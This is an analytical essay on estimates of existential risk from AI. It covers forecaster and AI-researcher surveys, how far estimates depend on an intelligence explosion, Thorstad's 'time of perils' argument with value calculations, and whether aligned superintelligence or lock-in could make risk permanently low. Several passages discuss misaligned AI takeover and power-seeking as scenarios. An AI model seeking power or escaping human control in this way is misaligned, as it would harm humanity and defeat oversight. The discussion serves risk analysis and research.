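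Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the sceptics found it most informative whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the worried group found it most informative whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs. People who trust different authorities will probably disagree about many things at once, so their views on any two of those things will be correlated.

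Familiarity with the subject is another possible common cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the 2023 study had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and remained sceptical.

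### Surveys of AI researchers

Much larger surveys measure how widespread concern is but provide less evidence about its causes. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each participant saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment": whether future AI advances would cause it, whether they would cause it within the next 100 years, or whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

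*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that for the version about future AI advances with no deadline, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. In the same study, the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their median before the event was about 50%. Some of the difference may come from the wording or the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk are not typical. Expert surveys can have a milder form of the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that researchers who consider the whole topic silly may not reply.

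None of the three wordings mentions an intelligence explosion, so a respondent who answers 5% might be imagining a sudden takeover, a century of gradual decline, or no particular scenario. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey specified no mechanism for extinction and was unclear about what the AI could do and when. Grace answered that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. She is right, and a question without a mechanism can show whether they do, but it can't show what their concern depends on.

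### Dividing the risk among scenarios

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance which routes to existential catastrophe they found most likely. They contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied (56%). Only some of the routes involved a rapidly growing superintelligence. However, the scenarios overlapped, and in a discussion under the survey the organisers advised readers to treat the results only as rough indications.

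Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't measure dependence by itself. Let $q$ be the share of the risk that involves an intelligence explosion, or $P(S \mid C)$ in the earlier notation. By Bayes' theorem, refuting the singularity hypothesis lowers an estimate by the fraction

$$\frac{q - P(S)}{1 - P(S)}$$

Ann thought AI would be fairly safe without an explosion. Her $q$ is 80% and her $P(S)$ is 20%, so her estimate falls by three quarters. Ben's $q$ is 28%, and his estimate falls by a tenth.

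Suppose a researcher assigns 30% of the risk to scenarios with an intelligence explosion. How much her estimate would change if the singularity hypothesis were refuted depends on how likely she thinks an explosion is. If she gives it a 20% chance, a refutation would lower her estimate by 12.5% rather than 30%, because the probability she had given to scenarios with an explosion would move to scenarios without one, which are also dangerous. If she gives it a 30% chance, her estimate wouldn't change. If she gives it a 50% chance, her estimate would go up, because she thinks the scenarios with an explosion are safer. Researchers who survey forecasters about scenarios therefore have to ask how likely an explosion is, as well as how much of the risk involves one.

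### Whether faster progress has moved the estimates

If the superforecasters' estimates were low mainly because they expected slow timelines, the progress of the last few years should have raised them. The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings of imminent superintelligence. It also found that only about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

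The panel has since raised its estimates of AI's impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect some developments sooner than experts do. If AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year for it is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. Superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while experts expect this by 2030.

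In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, at least in mathematics. If expectations about speed explained the difference in risk estimates, superforecasters should by now be about as worried as experts. The Institute's report on the 2026 results can't settle this because it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. It does show that 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. This suggests that expecting faster progress hasn't made superforecasters more pessimistic than experts, though someone can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of a terrible one. The comparison with 2022 is also rough, because the new panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

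### The question that would measure dependence

A direct test would be to ask the same people how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, how likely an intelligence explosion is by then, and how likely the catastrophe is if there is no explosion. The definition of catastrophe would have to include permanent loss of control. It would also help to ask about the risk if superintelligence arrives without an explosion, because a low estimate of the risk without an explosion might only mean that the forecaster expects AI to stall.

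Nobody seems to have published answers to these questions from a group of forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest, but they calculated the missing answer with a formula instead of asking for it. The formula assumes that each person's probabilities are consistent with one another, and often they aren't. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of an explosion at 10% might think carefully about a world without an explosion and put the risk there at 5%. She would then have to change at least one of her other figures, perhaps because she decides that she had expected an explosion all along or that 25% was too high.

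## The time of perils and the value of reducing risk

People who think AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century usually also think lowering that chance would be enormously valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these two beliefs are in tension. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does now, so surviving this century gains comparatively little. He disputes the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, far more than fighting poverty or disease. He thinks people with high estimates of the risk can best defend this claim with the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the present period.

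Thorstad's argument is about the value of lowering the risk, so someone can accept all of it without changing their estimate of the risk itself. He grants the 20% for the sake of argument, and he doesn't object to maximising expected value or counting future people's welfare in full.

### Why high risk makes the future short

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let $v$ be the value of each century of human life and $r$ the risk of extinction in each century (not the returns parameter, which has the same letter). If nothing after extinction has any value, the expected value of the future is

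$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

This comes to 4 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus the value of everything afterwards, which adds up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

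$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut adds more to our chance of survival, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 5% of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if the risk is 2%.

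Reducing risk is worth a little more if future centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk of 20% by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. The cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if value grows with the square of that number, and about 60 times as much if it grows with the cube, as it might while people settle space in every direction. Thorstad doesn't take endless exponential growth seriously. At 2.1% a year, average income would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

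Lowering the risk in every century also doesn't help much. A permanent cut of a tenth, from 20% to 18% per century, adds just over half a century to humanity's expected survival, because an 18% risk per century is still high enough to end humanity fairly soon.

### How a short time of perils changes the result

Suppose instead that the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level $q$. A future that starts after the drop is worth

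$$V = \frac{v(1-q)}{q}$$

Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk again raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. To reach safety, humanity then has to survive the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries, which has a probability of $(1-r)^{N-1}$. The main part of the gain is therefore

$$r(1-r)^{N-1} f V$$

The dangerous centuries themselves add a small gain, never more than $fv$. The table shows the total gain, in centuries' worth of value, from cutting a risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

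| Later risk per century | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the gain is about 16 centuries. The text of both Thorstad's preprint and the 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives 160, but their tables give 16. The figure of 160 is for a later risk of 0.01%.

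Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long and happy life, and should spend a lot to raise that chance. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

But if the danger ends with this century, mitigation is worth more when the risk is higher. The main term is then $rfV$, so removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth twice as much as removing a tenth of a 10% risk. The surprising result in the simple model comes from assuming that the risk will last, not from the present risk being high.

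### Wisdom, wealth and space

Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilisation will mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how gaining wisdom or such virtues would cut the risk as much as the argument requires, which is 200-fold if the risk is to fall from 20% to 0.1%.

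He uses unity as an example. If a country has 5% of the world's population, a government that answered to everyone in the world would have twenty times as many people to protect. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. He concludes that unity could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to decision-makers in countries with at least 5% of the world's population. Patience has a similar limit, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

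The calculation about unity measures how much a government would care, but unity could also remove some of the causes of danger. A united world has no enemy to fight a nuclear war against, for example, so the risk could fall more than twentyfold. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should expect such unity in the next few centuries.

He thinks the economic argument is among the best. In Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), one group of workers produces consumer goods $C$ and another produces safety $H$. The risk at any time is

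$$\delta_t = \delta\, C_t^{\,\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

where $\epsilon$ describes how strongly consumption raises the risk and $\beta$ how strongly safety lowers it. If the two are equal and both kinds of output double, the risk stays the same. But as people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. It then makes sense to move workers from consumption to safety. The risk first rises and later falls towards zero, unless consumption is much more dangerous than safety is protective.

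Such a decline can be valuable even if it is gradual. If the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that, it takes nearly eight centuries to fall below 0.1%, but humanity still has a 65% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would add 1.6 percentage points to that chance. The risk does have to fall fast enough, though. If it were one half this century, one third the next, one quarter the one after, and so on, humanity would be certain to go extinct eventually.

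Thorstad's main objection is that the danger from AI or engineered diseases comes from technology rather than consumption. In the model, technology helps to produce both consumption and safety, so we can't assume that the results still hold when technology becomes the source of risk. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks that developing one now would be a mistake. Finally, the model describes what a society *should* do. Real countries would rather let others pay for safety, and the need to win elections can lead politicians to choose differently from the model.

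In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a successor to the original paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the danger depend on the level of technology, which answers much of the first objection. They still find that the risk can rise and then fall, but only under good policy, which competition may prevent. One commenter on the original paper, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that a country afraid of conquest has a reason to develop dangerous weapons however rich it is. That seems the most serious problem for anyone who expects wealth alone to end the time of perils.

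Space settlement, the third reason, would mostly protect people from natural disasters, such as asteroids. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes combined. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would defeat a superintelligence in control of Earth.

### What aligned superintelligence would have to do

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. He reasonably says the question is too difficult for one paper, but many people who worry about AI rely on this possibility. His conclusion that the time of perils hypothesis lacks support therefore covers only the arguments he examined.

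David Bernard looks at the missing argument in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. He identifies 18 premises that the argument may need. Some say that the risk is high now, and others that the future will be good or that distant lives count fully. The remaining five are about what happens once people have built AI with the right goals:

- It is capable enough to deal with all the other existential risks.
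- It prevents anyone from building dangerous misaligned AI later.
- It keeps the right goals indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No unforeseen danger defeats it.

The first is less demanding than it sounds, because on Ord's figures AI wouldn't have to prevent supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts, which Bernard doubts it could do. If it removed only the dangers that people create, the remaining risk would be about 0.01% per century, as in the bottom row of the table. Removing those dangers is the harder part. If a small group can make a disease that kills everyone, and no defence works, AI would have to stop every such group from trying. This might require so much surveillance that people would refuse it.

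If each of the 18 premises has a 75% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all 18 are true is 0.56%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 0.0004%. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously, because the premises aren't independent and some may not be necessary. For example, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI too. Only the five premises in the list matter for the narrower question of whether AI would end the danger. Again assuming independence, the chance that all five are true is 24% at 75% each and 3% at 50% each.

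Carl Shulman is more optimistic. In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, he thinks we are more than 50% likely to reach a state in which the risk approaches zero within a few centuries. Nobody has good evidence for any particular number.

### Whether it has to come quickly

The time of perils has to be short, but a few centuries is short enough. AI could take thirty or even eighty years to go from the human level to superintelligence and still end the danger this century. In the table, waiting until the end of next century lowers the gain only from 20 to 16 centuries' worth. Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth therefore do little to weaken this argument, as long as AI eventually becomes capable enough to end the danger.

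Whether AI stops improving matters much more. Suppose AI never gets far beyond the human level but is still dangerous because there are many copies of it, or because companies and governments slowly hand over control to it. Such AI might not be able to prevent every other catastrophe. The risk could then stay high for centuries, and Thorstad's argument would apply in full. People who base high estimates on AI of this kind don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but they need another reason to think that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

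One real advantage of a faster transition is that humanity spends less time exposed to other dangers. Ord puts the risk over the next century at about 10% from AI and about 7% from everything else. Thirty extra years of exposure to those other dangers would add about two percentage points of risk. The extra time is worth taking if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to 7%. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is much more dangerous than a slow one should therefore prefer the slower transition.

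### Whether it needs a single ruler

A singleton would be well placed to keep the risk low, because no rival could ignore its rules, but a less centralised arrangement might also work. For example, several powers could agree to let AI systems inspect all large data centres and biological laboratories, and go on competing in everything else. They would need a reliable way to enforce a few prohibitions everywhere, but not one agent that decides everything. Gradual growth would make a singleton less likely and such an agreement more likely.

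Jess Riedel and Lukas Finnveden define lock-in, the lasting preservation of some feature of the world, differently. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel defines it through a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose values never change. Finnveden requires only that some property of the world will very probably last for a very long time. A stable agreement among several powers would meet Finnveden's definition, and the time of perils hypothesis requires nothing more than such an agreement.

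But such an agreement has more ways to fail. If each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody breaks it and causes a catastrophe, the risk is still about 10% per century, and the future after the perils supposedly end is worth less than ten centuries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne used the same yearly figure to argue that people can't expect to control AI for thousands of years. If they are right, their argument supports a high probability of catastrophe but also undermines the claim that preventing one soon has astronomical value.

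### How AI could make stability last

Human institutions rarely stay the same for more than a few centuries. Rulers die, their successors have different ideas, and foreign powers invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove such causes of change. In the forum summary, they write that AGI could preserve detailed values perfectly, and that institutions built on it could pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

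Digital error correction is part of the explanation. As *Weak point in most important century: lock-in* explains, a society that runs on computers can keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse unwanted changes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million checks.

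Comparing the nine copies reveals only independent errors, so it won't catch a mistake about what people value if all nine contain it. Accurate copying also doesn't protect an institution from a stronger opponent, so the AI has to be dominant as well as stable. The argument describes how later risk could in principle become very low, which wisdom and elections can't obviously achieve. It doesn't show that anybody will build such institutions, or that they would be good. Finnveden and his co-authors treat both as separate questions.

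The same technology could preserve a dictatorship, or the rule of a misaligned AI. But the simple model assumes that nothing after a catastrophe has any value, good or bad. If a misaligned AI would fill the next million years with suffering, preventing its takeover would be extremely valuable even if humanity would otherwise die out within a few centuries. Thorstad thinks that in many natural cases, relaxing the assumption won't make risk reduction more important, but this case seems to be an exception. A takeover by an AI that created good lives, however, would be a smaller loss than extinction.

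### The reply that AI is a single transition

Some people reject the idea that risk is constant from century to century. Goff (2025) summarises a distinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw, following earlier writers, between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as we stay at some level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. If building superintelligence is a transition, humanity has to get it right once, and there is no reason to count the same risk again in the next century.

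This can be true even if nobody knows when the transition will happen. Suppose it carries a 50% risk and is equally likely to come in any of the next ten centuries. The risk then averages 5% per century, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving all ten centuries and facing no further danger from AI. If the risk were instead a constant 5% per century forever, humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries but less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred. A forecaster who looked only at the next few centuries could easily confuse the two cases.

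But a single transition isn't enough to restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. Ord puts the risk this century at 10% from AI and 7% from everything else. If the danger from AI disappears after this century but the other 7% continues in each later century, lowering the risk from AI from 10% to 9% is worth about 0.13 centuries. If surviving the transition also lowers all later risk to 0.01% per century, the same reduction is worth 93 centuries, about 700 times as much. Nearly all of that value comes from AI reducing other dangers, so the reply still needs most of the premises in Bernard's list.

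It is also uncertain whether the risk from AI would end after the transition. The first nuclear weapons didn't destroy the world, but every decade since has brought some danger of nuclear war. Similarly, companies might keep building misaligned AI after one of them first builds an aligned system. The risk would then end only if something stopped them, and the obvious candidate is the first aligned superintelligence.

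If AI is a transition risk, speed matters differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that merely doing a dangerous experiment sooner doesn't change the total risk. But faster research does increase the total if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if the yearly danger grows with the square of the speed, doing the same research in half the time makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the overall risk. An intelligence explosion would probably increase the total risk in this way, because the AI would improve faster but people couldn't check it any faster.

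The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to stop technology altogether, since stopping leaves existing dangers in place, but it is a weak reason to rush to create superintelligence in particular.

### How confident anyone has to be

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in his 2022 working paper, and the later preprint says only that it is "not well supported". Neither claim defeats an expected-value argument for reducing risk. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of one in a million per century. Removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is then worth about 800 centuries in expectation, even if it is worth almost nothing in the other 95% of cases.

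To answer this, Thorstad has to either defend a much lower probability or object to basing so much on small probabilities. Bernard takes the second option seriously. He thinks acting on the argument looks fanatical if it is only 0.0004% likely to work, but not if it is 5% or 10% likely, since people buy insurance against less likely events. Which probability is closer to the truth depends mostly on the five premises about aligned AI, which Thorstad's published arguments against the hypothesis don't address.

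Uncertainty about the level of risk also strengthens the case for mitigation, though less than some of its defenders think. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* imagines someone who considers every level of constant risk per century equally likely. For that person, the chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. Each century humanity survives is evidence that the risk is low, so the chance falls to 1/3 in the second century, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the risk were known to be 50% per century. But even over a billion years, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is only about sixteen.

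The figure is much larger only if there is a substantial chance that the risk becomes tiny. The critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If that chance is even 1%, the expected future is at least 100,000 centuries long. Beckstead gives a good reason not to be extremely confident that the future will be short. But a 1% chance also needs an argument, because almost nothing we know of has stayed safe for a billion years. The best argument available is that AI could bring lasting stability.

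### Reducing the risk without astronomical value

According to Harris, Thorstad sees reducing existential risk as one of several competing global priorities. Thorstad sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes, and allows that some projects to prevent them may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction this century by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million of them in expectation, if the catastrophe would otherwise come while they are still living. A programme that achieved this for $10 billion would cost $1,250 per life. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death on the roads. The calculation doesn't include anyone born later, so it holds even if humanity will die out in the next century anyway.

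The doubtful assumption is that $10 billion would buy that much safety. If the future has astronomical value, this hardly matters, because a programme a million times less effective could still be worthwhile. Otherwise, the programme has to compete with vaccines and malaria nets, whose effects are measurable. Rethink Priorities suggests that work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animals when only the next few generations are counted.

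On this more modest view, the value of removing a given fraction of the risk rises with the probability of catastrophe. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, removing a tenth of that risk saves 80 million people in expectation. On Thorstad's estimate of about one in 4.5 million, it saves fewer than 200. If the aim is to protect people alive today, his arguments that AI is unlikely to seek power would therefore lower the priority of AI safety far more than his argument about the time of perils would.
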